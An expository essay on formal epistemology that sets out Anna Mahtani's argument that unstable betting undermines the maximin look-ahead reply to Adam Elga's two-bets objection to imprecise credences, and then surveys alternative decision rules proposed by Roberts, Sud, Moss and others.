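# Mahtani's unstable betting behaviour argument about imprecise credences

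## What are imprecise credences, and why does Elga think two bets refute them?

Mahtani's unstable betting behaviour argument belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses when she does not know how things will turn out. It concerns people whose confidence in a claim covers a range of numbers rather than a single number. The philosopher Anna Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argued that such people typically bet unpredictably, and that this undermines a popular answer to an earlier puzzle from Adam Elga. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, described a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit, and argued that anyone who accepts ranges of confidence has no good explanation of why it is irrational to turn both bets down. Peter Hammond had published a very similar example in 1988, according to the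 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), but Elga's version brought the problem back to philosophers' attention.

### Confidence without a number

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, measured from 0 to 1. Some credences are easy to state. For example, anyone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Mahtani gives a harder case, the claim that it will rain in London at midday on New Year's Day 2025, which was still years away when she wrote. Someone who is confident of neither rain nor a dry day presumably has a credence somewhere in the middle. If pressed, they can give a number such as 0.424, but they will not know that it is their credence, and it is hard to see what fact about them could make 0.424 right and 0.425 wrong.

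Mahtani argues that choosing 0.5 because it lies exactly halfway does not answer the charge of arbitrariness. She compares the claim that it will rain in London at midday with the claim that it will rain there both at midday and at 11.50 that morning. Her credence in the second claim should presumably be lower than her credence in the first, so she cannot give 0.5 to both. If she gives 0.5 to the first, she still has no idea what credence to give the second.

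Many philosophers conclude that a rational agent need not have a single number for her credence in a claim. They usually make this exact with probability functions. A probability function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every claim the agent can consider. It assigns 1 to what is certain, and when two claims are incompatible, it assigns the claim that one or the other is true the sum of their numbers. On the orthodox view, one such function represents all of a rational agent's opinions, while on the rival view it takes a set of them, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. Her credence in a claim is then the range of numbers that the functions in the set assign to it, say 0.1 to 0.8, and it is imprecise if they assign more than one number.

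Mahtani's later handbook chapter, *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the rule that whatever holds across all the functions in such a set holds of the agent. If every function assigns at most 0.4 to snow in London next New Year's Day, then her credence in it is at most 0.4. If every function assigns a higher probability to snow on New Year's Day than to snow at midsummer, she is more confident of the former. Where the functions differ, the question of what exactly she thinks has no answer. The set also contains information that the ranges leave out. Suppose her credence in rain at midday ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and her credence in rain both at midday and at a second time ranges from 0.05 to 0.7. Although the ranges overlap a great deal, no function in the set makes rain at both times more probable than rain at midday, so she has a definite opinion about which is more probable.

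None of this is about people who have an exact credence and cannot find out what it is. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that orthodox theorists kept hearing it that way. They would agree that nobody can measure a person's confidence to three decimal places, and take themselves to have met the objection. Levi's point was that the state itself may contain several functions, each one permissible for working out what to do. (He kept the word "imprecise" for the measurement problem and called the real thing "indeterminate". Most later writers, Mahtani among them, say "imprecise" for what Levi meant by "indeterminate".)

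### Why the evidence might call for a range

The main motive for imprecise credences is evidential. Levi held that on some bodies of evidence a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and that an agent can recognise this without being confused about her own mind. The philosopher James M. Joyce made a related point by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose an agent knows that one coin is fair, and it has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. A second coin has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. In both cases her evidence favours heads no more than tails. An orthodox agent has credence 0.5 in heads for each coin, although she knows a good deal about one and almost nothing about the other. An agent with credal sets assigns heads 0.5 for the fair coin and a wide range, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, for the unknown coin.

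Orthodox theorists can reply that the two credences of 0.5 respond differently to new evidence. One more head barely changes the agent's opinion of the well-tested fair coin but changes her opinion of the other coin a lot. This captures a real difference, but many people also prefer to bet on the fair coin, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the reply gives the agent no reason to do so.

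A coin's symmetry makes a credence of 0.5 in heads seem natural even to someone who knows nothing else about the coin. Elga gives an example without that symmetry. A stranger in the street pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-size tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? Elga suggests 54%, 91% and 18%, but the evidence doesn't favour any of them. More computing power wouldn't help, because the problem is that the evidence settles so little. Elga presents this case for imprecise credences with some sympathy before arguing against them.

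Joyce thinks unspecific evidence requires an imprecise credence, while others think rationality merely permits one. Elga argues that rationality never permits one, so if he is right, both views are wrong. His argument still allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different credences, provided each has an exact one.

### The two bets

Elga objects that nobody can say how an imprecise credence should guide action. For exact credences, the standard account is expected utility theory, on which an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much she values an outcome. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in it and adds up the results. Suppose a bet wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise, and her credence in rain is 0.2. Accepting the bet has an expected utility of 0.2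 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8, and refusing it has an expected utility of 0, so she should accept.

Now let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers the agent two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: if H is true she loses $10; otherwise she wins $15.
- Bet B: if H is true she wins $15; otherwise she loses $10.

She knows from the start that she will be offered both bets. Between the two offers, she neither gains nor loses evidence about H, and she does not reassess the evidence she has. She cares only about money and values each additional dollar equally.

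Bet A amounts to buying a $10 ticket that pays $25 if H is false, and Bet B to buying a $10 ticket that pays $25 if H is true. Exactly one of the tickets will pay. Someone who buys both spends $20 and collects $25, so she gains $5 whether or not H is true, while someone who buys neither gains nothing.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position will accept at least one of the bets. He does not say she must accept both, since someone nearly certain of rain expects to do better with Bet B alone.

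An agent with an exact credence always satisfies the premise. Let x be her credence in H. Accepting Bet A has an expected utility of −10x + 15(1 − x), or 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is less than 3/5, so she should accept it then. Accepting Bet B has an expected utility of 15x − 10(1 − x), or 25x − 10, which is positive when x is more than 2/5. Every number from 0 to 1 is below 3/5, above 2/5, or both, so no exact credence would lead her to reject both bets.

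| Credence in H | Expected utility of accepting A | Expected utility of accepting B | Bets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | −7.5 | A only |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | both |
| 0.8 | −5 | 10 | B only |

Even if she judges each bet separately, she ends up with the combination that is best by her credence. Bet B alone is worth more than the certain $5 exactly when x is above 3/5, which is where she stops accepting Bet A.

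### What happens with a range

Suppose instead that her credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected utility of accepting Bet A now depends on which function in her credal set is used. It is 12.5 by the function that gives H 0.1, and −5 by the function that gives H 0.8. The most natural view is that she may either accept or reject the bet. This follows from a permissive choice rule, under which an act is rationally permitted if it maximises expected utility by at least one function in the credal set.

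Levi's own theory is built around such a rule. He calls an option E-admissible if it is best according to some permissible function, and he requires a rational agent to choose among the E-admissible options, which further tests may narrow down. He used the rule to defend a common pattern of preferences in a case made famous by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely than red, so no single probability function fits both. Levi saw nothing wrong with this, arguing that an agent facing two separate decisions need not be guided by the same function in each.

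In the two-bets case that freedom costs her money. She may reject Bet A, because rejecting it is the better act by the function that gives H 0.8. A moment later she may also reject Bet B, because accepting it is worth −7.5 by the function that gives H 0.1. So the permissive rule lets her reject both bets and gain nothing. This result depends on the bets being offered one at a time. If the bookmaker gave her a single choice between taking both bets, one or neither, taking both would be worth 5 and taking neither would be worth 0 by every function in her set, so the same rule would forbid her to reject both.

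The result also does not depend on the range being very wide. Elga notes that someone can construct a pair of bets with the same result for any imprecise credence. With a range of 0.45 to 0.55, for example, the bookmaker could charge 48 cents for a ticket paying $1 if H is true and 48 cents for a ticket paying $1 if H is false. A permissive rule makes each purchase optional, even though buying both guarantees a profit of 4 cents.

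Elga's two bets together guarantee a gain of $5, whether or not H is true. His objection to an agent who turns down both is that she could see in advance that she would be $5 better off accepting both. Her case differs from a Dutch Book, the better-known device in arguments of this kind, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever takes them. She misses a sure gain but loses nothing she started with.

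Levi looked at a similar case and accepted that a rational agent may reject both bets. Elga finds this implausible, but admits that he has no further argument and can only invite readers to picture the agent vividly and agree that something has gone wrong with her. Mahtani thinks no special notion of rationality is needed to criticise the agent, because rejecting both bets "would just be a stupid thing to do". That seems right for a case this simple, where the second bet comes right after the first, and most of the replies to Elga grant it.

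### Too loose and too strict

A defender of imprecise credences could switch to a stricter rule, such as the midpoint rule, which has the agent bet as though her credence were the midpoint of her range. If her range is 0.1 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.45, which lies between the two thresholds, so she accepts both bets and collects her $5. An agent who follows this rule bets on H exactly as some agent with a precise credence would, and no agent with a precise credence rejects both bets.

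Elga objects that the rule defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next object from the stranger's bag is toothpaste. If the onlooker's range is 10% to 80%, the midpoint rule requires her to value the ticket at $45 and pay at most that much. But if her evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is surely too thin to support a price of exactly $45. The objection applies equally to any other rule that turns a range into one exact price. A defender could insist that only belief, not betting, needs to be imprecise. Even so, the midpoint rule makes ranges much less useful for explaining choice. In Ellsberg's urn, the range for black runs from 0 to 2/3, so its midpoint is 1/3, the same as the credence for red. An agent who follows the midpoint rule would therefore have no reason to prefer the bet with the known odds.

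Elga therefore asks for a rule strict enough to make it irrational to reject both bets, but loose enough that Bet B, offered alone, remains optional for someone whose range straddles 2/5. The rule should also have a justification beyond fitting this example. He could think of only three kinds of rule that might qualify: those on which acting narrows the agent's credences, those on which it commits her to a plan, and those on which her acts are judged together as a sequence. He rejected all three and concluded that perfect rationality requires exact credences. The replies that Mahtani attacks start from maximin, which Elga had at first classed with the permissive rules. Under maximin, an agent picks the act whose lowest expected utility across her credal set is highest.

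## Why does Mahtani think unstable betting defeats the look-ahead reply?

Elga classed maximin with the permissive rules because it gives the same bad result when applied to each bet separately. For the agent whose credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A alone could be worth as little as −5 and Bet B alone as little as −7.5, so maximin requires her to reject either one if the bookmaker offers it by itself. If she simply combined these answers, she would reject both bets.

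### Looking ahead with maximin

In the two-bets case, however, she knows about Bet B before she decides on Bet A. According to the look-ahead reply, she should reason backward from the second decision to the first, as a game theorist would. When she reaches the second decision, she will have either accepted or rejected Bet A, and she can compare her options in each case.

| What she did about A | Her choice on B | Lowest expected utility overall |
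|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accept | 5 |
| Accepted | Reject | −5 |
| Rejected | Accept | −7.5 |
| Rejected | Reject | 0 |

She will accept B if she has accepted A, which makes her $5 gain certain, and she will reject B if she has rejected A. She can work this out before the first offer, so her decision about A is a choice between taking both bets and taking neither. Taking both is worth $5 according to every credence function in her set, and taking neither is worth $0, so maximin requires her to accept A and then B.

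The decision theorist Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points on Elga in a long email correspondence. Sahlin and Weirich defended maximin against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Chandler worked out the reply in detail in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Bradley and Steele (2014) also make the point in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, but their main answer to Elga is different. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his remark about maximin was wrong and that the rule escapes his argument.

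Maximin forbids Bet B when the bookmaker offers it alone but requires it once the agent holds Bet A, which may seem odd. Elga objects to some other proposals, arguing that rationality can't make different demands in two situations that are alike in every respect the agent cares about. Mahtani thinks this objection doesn't apply to maximin. An agent who follows maximin cares about the lowest expected utility of her options, and accepting B could be worth as little as −7.5 in the first situation but is worth 5 in the second.

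Chandler specified what the agent has to know. She must be certain that she will choose rationally when Bet B arrives, that her credence in H won't have changed, and that she will remember what she did about Bet A. She must also know her own credal set. Chandler proved that under these conditions an agent who follows maximin never rejects both bets, whatever her range. He added that Elga had given no reason to expect a rational agent to accept at least one bet when she lacks this knowledge. The fact that accepting both bets is better than accepting neither doesn't provide a reason, because the bookmaker never offers her a choice between those two options.

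### The price of maximin

In the errata Elga also mentions a drawback of maximin. It sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, a result he credits to Seidenfeld. For example, suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin has landed heads, which she values at $50. Her credence in an unrelated claim U runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Before she hears how the coin landed, she can find out whether it "matches" U, meaning that it landed heads and U is true, or it landed tails and U is false. If it matches, heads is as probable as U, so her credence in heads spreads to the range 0.1 to 0.9. If it doesn't match, heads is as probable as U's being false, which gives the same range. Either way, the ticket's lowest expected value drops to $10.

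Now suppose she knows a buyer will offer her $20 for the ticket. She will sell if she learns about the match first, and otherwise she will keep a ticket she values at $50. Under maximin, she would therefore pay $5, or anything up to $30, to stay ignorant. Yet she could have learned the answer for free and kept the ticket by refusing the offer.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove a much more general result of this kind. It applies to agents who would rather bet on H than on U and would also rather bet against H than against U, like someone who prefers known odds in Ellsberg's cases. Given fairly weak assumptions about how such agents learn and choose, they will pay to avoid learning something even when they look ahead.

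That is a serious problem, but Mahtani doesn't want to argue against maximin in this way. A defender can say that paying to avoid information is less bad than requiring an exact credence in everything. And even if one rule proves unacceptable, theorists can keep proposing new ones. So she looks for something that every version of the look-ahead reply needs.

Maximax, for instance, tells an agent to choose the act with the greatest maximum expected utility. In the two-bets case, she would reject B after accepting A, because A alone is worth 12.5 by her most favourable credence function and both bets together are worth only 5. After rejecting A, she would accept B, which is worth up to 10. She therefore accepts A and rejects B, which satisfies Elga's premise. Chandler left open whether maximax always avoids rejecting both bets, but Mahtani counts it among the rules that can handle the case.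 Except when there are ties, such rules determine what a rational agent will do at the second bet, so she can predict it from the start.

Under permissive rules, the agent can't work out whether she will accept Bet B just from knowing that she will be rational. Mahtani checks this by letting her take her first choice into account. If she has accepted Bet A, the credence function that gives H 0.8 favors accepting Bet B, with an expected value of 5 against −5 for rejecting it. The function that gives H 0.1 favors rejecting Bet B, with an expected value of 12.5 against 5 for accepting it. She may therefore do either. If she has rejected Bet A, Bet B is also optional, just as it would be on its own.

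Chandler showed that such an agent can still end up with nothing. He considers a credal set with two functions, one certain that H is true and the other certain that it is false. The agent thinks she has a 50% chance of accepting B, whether or not she accepts A. According to the function that is certain of H, rejecting A is worth 7.5 and accepting it is worth −2.5. A permissive rule therefore allows her to reject A, and afterwards it allows her to reject B.

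### Bets that could have gone the other way

Mahtani argues that people with imprecise credences are usually no better able to predict their own choices, whatever rule a theorist proposes. Her example is a ticket that costs $v and pays $1 if H is true, where H is a claim like the one about rain in London on a distant New Year's Day. Most people would happily buy the ticket for 1 cent and refuse it at 99 cents, but at 45 cents they might waver. They could answer if someone made them, but they might easily have answered differently with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani calls this unstable betting behaviour.

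With a fair coin, the instability almost disappears. Someone who knows that the coin is fair and cares only about money will reliably buy a $1 ticket on heads for less than 50 cents and refuse it for more. Her choice could go either way only at exactly 50 cents. Mahtani claims that if someone's credence in H is the range 0.1 to 0.8, her choice about a $1 ticket on H will typically be unstable at every price from 10 to 80 cents.

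Mahtani compares unstable betting with guessing how many sweets are in a large jar after a brief look. Anyone can say that the jar holds at least one sweet and fewer than a million. But if the question is whether it holds at least 150, and a right answer wins the jar, a person may toss a coin, go with a feeling, or be swayed by some irrelevant detail of the room. The comparison concerns only the behaviour, since the jar holds a definite number of sweets, while on the imprecise view the agent's credence in rain has no definite value.

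Choices made like this are hard to predict. Even an onlooker who had all of the agent's evidence and knew what she wanted couldn't say whether she would buy the ticket at 45 cents, and neither could the agent herself. Mahtani grants that someone with a brain scanner might be able to, but points out that people don't have one when they bet on the rain or in the two-bets case. If they could foresee their choices in the second case but not in the first, the difference would need explaining.

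Suppose the agent has rejected Bet A and is now offered Bet B. Bet B costs her $10 and pays $25 if H is true, which is the same rate as paying 40 cents for a $1 ticket. Since 0.4 lies well inside her range, her choice should be unstable. Mahtani says that similar reasoning applies if she has accepted Bet A, and Bet B does still add a $10 ticket that pays $25 if H is true. So when she is offered Bet A, she can't tell what she will do about Bet B, and she can't treat her decision about A as a choice between taking both bets and taking neither.

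She could resolve to accept Bet B, but Mahtani says that this is "a different matter" from predicting that she will. A resolution helps her predict her choice only if she has reason to think she will keep it, and maximin alone gives her no such reason if she doesn't reliably follow it.

### How much does she need to foresee?

The argument moves rather quickly from "she can't be sure what she will do" to "looking ahead won't help her". Chandler values Bet A by weighting its payoffs according to the agent's chances of later accepting Bet B. We can use the same method to test this step, though the calculation below appears in neither his paper nor Mahtani's.

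Let q be the chance that she accepts B if she has accepted A, and r the chance that she accepts B if she has rejected A. Assume that neither chance depends on whether H is true. If she accepts A, she has a chance q of a certain $5 and a chance 1 − q of holding Bet A alone, whose lowest expected utility is −5. That makes the lowest expected utility of accepting A equal to 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5. The lowest expected utility of rejecting A is −7.5r. Maximin therefore favours accepting A whenever

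10q + 7.5r > 5.

If she will decide about B by tossing a fair coin, then q and r are both 1/2, the left side is 8.75, and she should accept A. If she expects to turn B down most of the time, with q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the left side is only 2.75, so she should reject A and will probably end up with neither bet. But she should accept A whenever q is above 1/2, whatever r is. If she has no idea what she will do, so that q and r could each be anything from 0 to 1, maximin still favours A, because her lowest possible expected utility is −5 if she accepts it and −7.5 if she rejects it.

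Accepting Bet A is enough to satisfy Elga's premise, so an agent who follows maximin at the first bet usually doesn't need to know what she will do at the second. It also seems likely that q is high. Few people who already hold Bet A would toss a coin to decide whether to accept Bet B, since accepting it locks in $5, which Mahtani herself calls "safely profitable".

Mahtani's argument still has force, though, because the first choice may be unstable too. Bet A is a $10 ticket that pays $25 if H is false, which is again 40 cents on the dollar. The agent's credence that H is false runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so this price is also inside her range, and on Mahtani's view she may well turn the bet down on a whim. A defender of maximin can reply that she was then irrational to reject Bet A. But the defender must then call an ordinary whim irrational, even though people have such whims whenever they have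 no idea what a bet is worth. Mahtani's complaint is that the look-ahead reply assumes people's choices follow a strict rule in just the cases where they seem not to. The calculation doesn't answer that complaint, although it does show that her point about foresight is weaker than she suggests.

### Is unstable betting really the mark of an imprecise credence?

One might object that a rational agent wouldn't be unstable in the two-bets case, since she would hardly turn down both bets. Mahtani agrees that the agent wouldn't turn down both. She thinks we need to explain why sensible people waver over single bets on the rain but wouldn't throw away the sure $5. Maximin explains why they wouldn't throw away the $5 by assuming that they follow a certain rule, but if they followed that rule everywhere, they wouldn't waver over single bets.

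Mahtani says only that instability is typical of imprecise credences, and she explains in a footnote why it isn't universal. An agent might arbitrarily adopt the policy of accepting every bet that her evidence and preferences leave open. If she follows it reliably, her betting is stable and she can predict that she will accept both of Elga's bets. An agent with the opposite policy would be just as predictable and would reject both, so being able to predict one's choices doesn't guarantee the $5.

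Another kind of stability is more troublesome for Mahtani's argument. Mahtani asks why anyone would say that a person whose betting was perfectly stable lacked exact credences. One answer is a gap between buying and selling prices. An agent who follows maximin with the range 0.1 to 0.8 won't buy a $1 ticket on H for 45 cents, because its lowest expected value is 10 cents. She also won't sell one for 45 cents, because by one of her functions she expects to pay out 80 cents. She refuses both deals every time. An agent with an exact credence would want to make one of the two deals, unless her credence was exactly 0.45. Imprecise credences can also explain the stable behaviour of people who consistently prefer known odds in Ellsberg's cases.

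In a later paper, *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, Mahtani acknowledges that many writers identify imprecise credences by this gap in prices, and says that her own view is about something else. She imagines someone who has to name a single rate for bets on whether a neighbour has a tin of sardines, before learning which side of the bet she will be on. She might say 0.356 or just as easily 0.357, and neither answer would make her irrational. Mahtani defines a person's credal state by all the answers she could easily have given. On that definition, someone with imprecise credences will almost automatically have unstable betting behaviour. A defender of maximin who starts from the gap in prices needn't accept the definition.

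Mahtani relies on readers' sense of how they would bet rather than on experiments. Her description is convincing for claims about sardines or distant weather, but less so as an account of everyone with imprecise credences. The look-ahead reply still works for an agent who actually refuses every bet she must refuse under maximin.

### Rules as models, and vague credences

Mahtani doesn't defend the idea that maximin and its relatives must be wrong altogether if imprecise credences go with unstable betting. She finds it worth pursuing, but she sees several ways for the theorists who propose these rules to accommodate unstable betting. They could say that the rules are idealised models of rational behaviour that nobody has to match exactly, that the agent's credences or preferences shift a little from moment to moment, or that her credal state is vague, so that often no particular act is definitely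 required. The look-ahead reply can't use any of these responses, because it requires the agent to know before the first bet which act the rule will require at the second, and to know that she will do it.

Vagueness may still help a defender who doesn't look ahead. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats "her credence" as a vague expression and each function in her credal set as an acceptable way of making it exact. A claim about what is rational for her is definitely true only if it is true by every function. Suppose she rejects both bets. Rejecting B was a mistake by a function that gives H 0.8, rejecting A was a mistake by one that gives H 0.1, and both rejections were mistakes by one that gives H 0.5. So she has definitely done something irrational, although there may be no fact about which choice was irrational.

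Roberts doesn't have to say that rejecting A obliges her to accept B. By the function that gives H 0.1, rejecting A was a mistake and accepting B would only add another. The rational status of Bet B is therefore the same whether or not the bookmaker offered her Bet A beforehand, as Elga demanded. This view doesn't depend on predicting her choice, so Mahtani's argument doesn't apply to it. Its weakness is that it gives her little help when the second bet arrives. She knows that if she rejects B she will definitely have been irrational, but it isn't definitely true that she ought to accept it.

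## Which answers are still open to a defender of imprecise credences?

Mahtani turns her objection to the look-ahead reply into a test for other proposals. She asks defenders of imprecise credences for a rule of choice that meets two requirements:

1. The rule respects the fact that people with imprecise credences typically have unstable betting behaviour.
2. The rule makes it irrational to reject both bets in the two-bets case.

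Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. A permissive rule lets the agent waver over any bet priced within her range, but it also lets her reject both of Elga's bets. The midpoint rule forbids her to reject both, as does maximin if she follows it strictly, but neither lets her waver. Mahtani looks among the proposals that Elga had already rejected for a rule that meets both requirements.

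### The cancelled bets

According to the narrowing proposal, when an agent acts, she discards every function in her credal set on which the act wasn't best. Suppose her credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and she rejects Bet A. Her range shrinks to 0.6 to 0.8, and since Bet B is worth accepting at any credence above 0.4, she will accept it. Her choice about Bet A could still have gone either way, so the proposal allows unstable betting as Mahtani first defines it.

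Mahtani thinks that such an agent's choices will typically vary over time as well. In her example, a bookmaker offers the agent two tickets, one for 50 cents and the other for 51 cents, each paying $1 if H is true. On a whim, the agent buys both. Five minutes later the bookmaker tells her that the betting slips have blown away, so the bets are void and she can choose again. She has learned nothing about H, but Mahtani claims that she might now refuse both tickets without being irrational.

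The narrowing proposal doesn't allow the agent to buy the 51-cent ticket and then refuse the 50-cent one. When she bought the 51-cent ticket, she discarded every function that gives H less than 0.51. By every remaining function, the 50-cent ticket is worth at least a cent more than it costs, so she would be irrational to refuse it. The example needs two prices because if both tickets cost 50 cents, she would keep the function that gives H exactly 0.5, and by that function refusing is as good as buying.

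Elga had a different objection to narrowing. Suppose someone with a very imprecise credence in rain puts on an uncomfortable rain poncho. The proposal requires her to become confident that it will rain, or that it won't if she puts on a suede jacket instead. But she knows that her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Mahtani's objection is about behaviour, and it depends on her claim that sensible people would change their bets within five minutes. Some would no doubt repeat their first answer to avoid thinking again, but it is hard to see why the others should count as irrational.

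### Sequences and plans

The sequence proposal does not change the agent's credences. No function in her set favours rejecting both bets, so rejecting both is an irrational series of acts, even though each refusal is permissible on its own. Under the planning proposal, an agent who acts also forms a plan to make her later acts fit that act, and she carries it out unless something unforeseen happens. If she rejects Bet A, she plans to accept Bet B.

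The cancelled bets seem to cause trouble here too, since no function favours both buying the 51-cent ticket at ten and refusing the 50-cent ticket five minutes later. Mahtani replies that not every series of acts has to count as a sequence. Perhaps the agent must suspect that she will carry out the whole series, or see its parts as belonging to a larger action. In the two-bets case she knows from the start that both offers are coming, whereas she does not expect the second round of tickets. Similarly, a rational agent may have to plan for Elga's two bets without having to plan for every eventuality, such as a gust of wind. Mahtani therefore thinks both proposals may meet her requirements, and she regards them as the serious contenders.

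A defender of the sequence proposal might not need to say which series count. The bookmaker cancelled the first tickets, so the agent neither gained nor lost money on them. When she refuses the second offer, she ends up where she would have been if she had refused all along, and that is the best result by any function that gives H less than 0.5. If the proposal is to judge a series by its total payoff, she has done nothing wrong.

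### Sally's two situations

Elga rejects both proposals because of an example about Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence that it will rain. In one situation, she has rejected Bet A and is now considering Bet B. In the other, Bet B is the only bet she is ever offered. Her opinion about the rain and the possible payoffs of accepting or rejecting Bet B are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in one and leave it optional in the other. But both proposals imply that it can, because rejecting Bet B would break her plan or complete an irrational sequence only if she had already rejected Bet A. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, compares treating the situations differently to sunk-cost reasoning, in which an irrelevant past decision influences a present one.

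A defender of the sequence proposal can say that Sally may reject Bet B in both situations, and that only the pair of refusals is irrational. Elga anticipates this and answers that she can reject Bet B and remain perfectly rational if it is the only bet, but not if she has already rejected Bet A. They disagree about whether to assess the rationality of choices one at a time. Brian Weatherson holds that a rule for imprecise credences must be about whether sets of decisions are reasonable, and Mahtani reports that Robert Williams agrees. She adds that a defender could accuse Elga of exploiting our uncertainty about whether the two refusals form a sequence. Sud objects on more practical grounds that a decision rule should tell an agent whether she may do something at the time she has to decide, and it doesn't help Sally much to hear that she may reject Bet B but will then have been irrational.

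A defender who adopts the planning proposal might say that the situations differ because Sally has a plan in only one of them. Elga replies that if she minds breaking her plans, she cares about something besides money, contrary to the description of the case. If she doesn't mind, he sees no reason for her to keep the plan, and he thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

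Michael Bratman offers a reason for Sally to keep her plan. He appeals to the value of governing oneself, and argues that a rational agent retains an intention as long as her assessment of the reasons for it stays the same. Sally's hasn't changed. Resolute choice theorists, such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, also argue that rational agents should follow their plans, other things being equal. They point to circumstances in which people who keep their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. There is some tension between the two defences, since Elga cites Bratman for an objection to resolute choice. The objection is modelled on the charge that a utilitarian is guilty of rule-worship if she sticks to a rule when breaking it would do more good.

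Both defences also concern plans that an agent already has. If Sally rejects Bet A on a whim and gives no thought to Bet B, she has no plan to keep. The planning proposal must therefore also require her to form one. That seems reasonable in the two-bets case, where planning takes a moment and excludes the one outcome that no function in her set favours, but the requirement needs a separate defence.

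### May she reject both after all?

Bradley and Steele deny the second requirement, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, explains that their theory needs to exclude only rules that oblige an agent to accept a sure loss, not rules that merely permit one. Missing the sure $5 counts as such a loss, but a permissive rule never obliges the agent to miss it. Mahtani's point about instability doesn't undermine this reply, since a permissive rule allows the agent to waver over both bets.

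Bradley thinks it is still an open question what should count as success for an agent with imprecise credences. Someone who knows how things will turn out can do better than someone who knows only the chances, so perhaps people with imprecise credences must settle for even less. That's a fair point about many decisions, but in the two-bets case the agent can see, without knowing anything about H, that she could do better than reject both bets. A permissive rule also doesn't explain why sensible people avoid rejecting both. An agent who decided each bet by tossing a fair coin would reject both a quarter of the time.

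Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), permits the two refusals only in some circumstances. According to Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022), Moss thinks that an agent acts on one function in her credal set, the one she "identifies with", and that she can later identify with another. In Moss's example, a woman's elderly mother must move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. After agonising, she concludes that her mother will probably be happier with her. A friend offers her 5,000 frequent-flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and she refuses because her mother would use the bus. The next morning she has second thoughts, without any new evidence. Another friend offers six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and she refuses because she now expects to be flying out to visit. The two trades together would have gained her a bus ticket. Moss thinks she acted rationally,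 even if she knew that both offers were coming.

Mahtani finds this persuasive. She grants that an agent who genuinely changes her mind may reject both bets, and she designs the two-bets case to rule out such a change. The bets come in quick succession, and H matters too little to agonise over. Moss thinks people don't usually change their minds so quickly or with so little effort, so she can agree that rejecting both bets in this case would be irrational.

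The cancelled bets are harder for Moss, because the agent there switches within five minutes, on a whim, over a claim that isn't worth agonising about. If she can come to identify with a different function that easily, Moss needs to explain why she can't do so between Bet A and Bet B.

Lennertz's development of the view suggests an answer. He treats identifying with a function as a kind of acceptance, as when a lawyer takes a client's innocence for granted in court without believing it. A person can rationally accept different things in different contexts, but someone who kept switching while making a decision would be too fractured to deliberate. A defender could say that the cancelled round ended one deliberation and the new offer began another, while an agent facing Elga's two bets is still deliberating about a pair she knew of from the start. This reply works much like narrowing, except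 that the agent's credences stay the same, so the objection about the poncho doesn't apply. Sally would then accept different things in her two situations, though Elga could still ask why that should matter to someone who cares only about money.

### Testing Roberts and Sud

Mahtani's paper seems to have received no published reply. Roberts, Sud, Moss, and Bradley and Steele were answering Elga before it appeared. Bradley and Lennertz wrote later, but they also respond to Elga. We can still test the earlier proposals against Mahtani's requirements.

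Roberts meets the second requirement, since his view that imprecise credences are vague makes an agent who rejects both bets definitely irrational. He also meets the first in its original form. Whether a single bet within her range is rational is a borderline matter, so she isn't definitely irrational whether she accepts or rejects it. But his reasoning also implies that she definitely made a mistake at some point in the case of the cancelled bets. Buying the 51-cent ticket was a mistake according to every function that gives H less than 0.51, refusing the 50-cent ticket was a mistake according to every function that gives H more than 0.5, and every function falls into at least one of these groups. Roberts could reply that the mistake was harmless. He can't easily say that the acceptable functions changed during the five minutes, because if they could also change between Bet A and Bet B,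 rejecting both would no longer be definitely irrational.

Sud's forward-looking rule handles the cancelled bets better. A series of acts is admissible if it is best according to at least one function in the agent's credal set. The rule permits an act only if it begins an admissible series. It also forbids an act that could lead to an inadmissible series if some other act would guarantee an admissible one, whatever she permissibly does later.

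If she rejects Bet A, she might also reject Bet B, and no function favours that series. If she accepts Bet A, either choice about Bet B completes an admissible series. So she must accept Bet A, and Bet B is then optional. She doesn't need to predict her second choice, so Mahtani's objection to the look-ahead reply doesn't apply. Because the rule ignores past choices, it treats Sally's two situations alike. It also lets the agent change her mind about the cancelled tickets, since she didn't expect the second offer and needn't consider her first answer when that offer comes.

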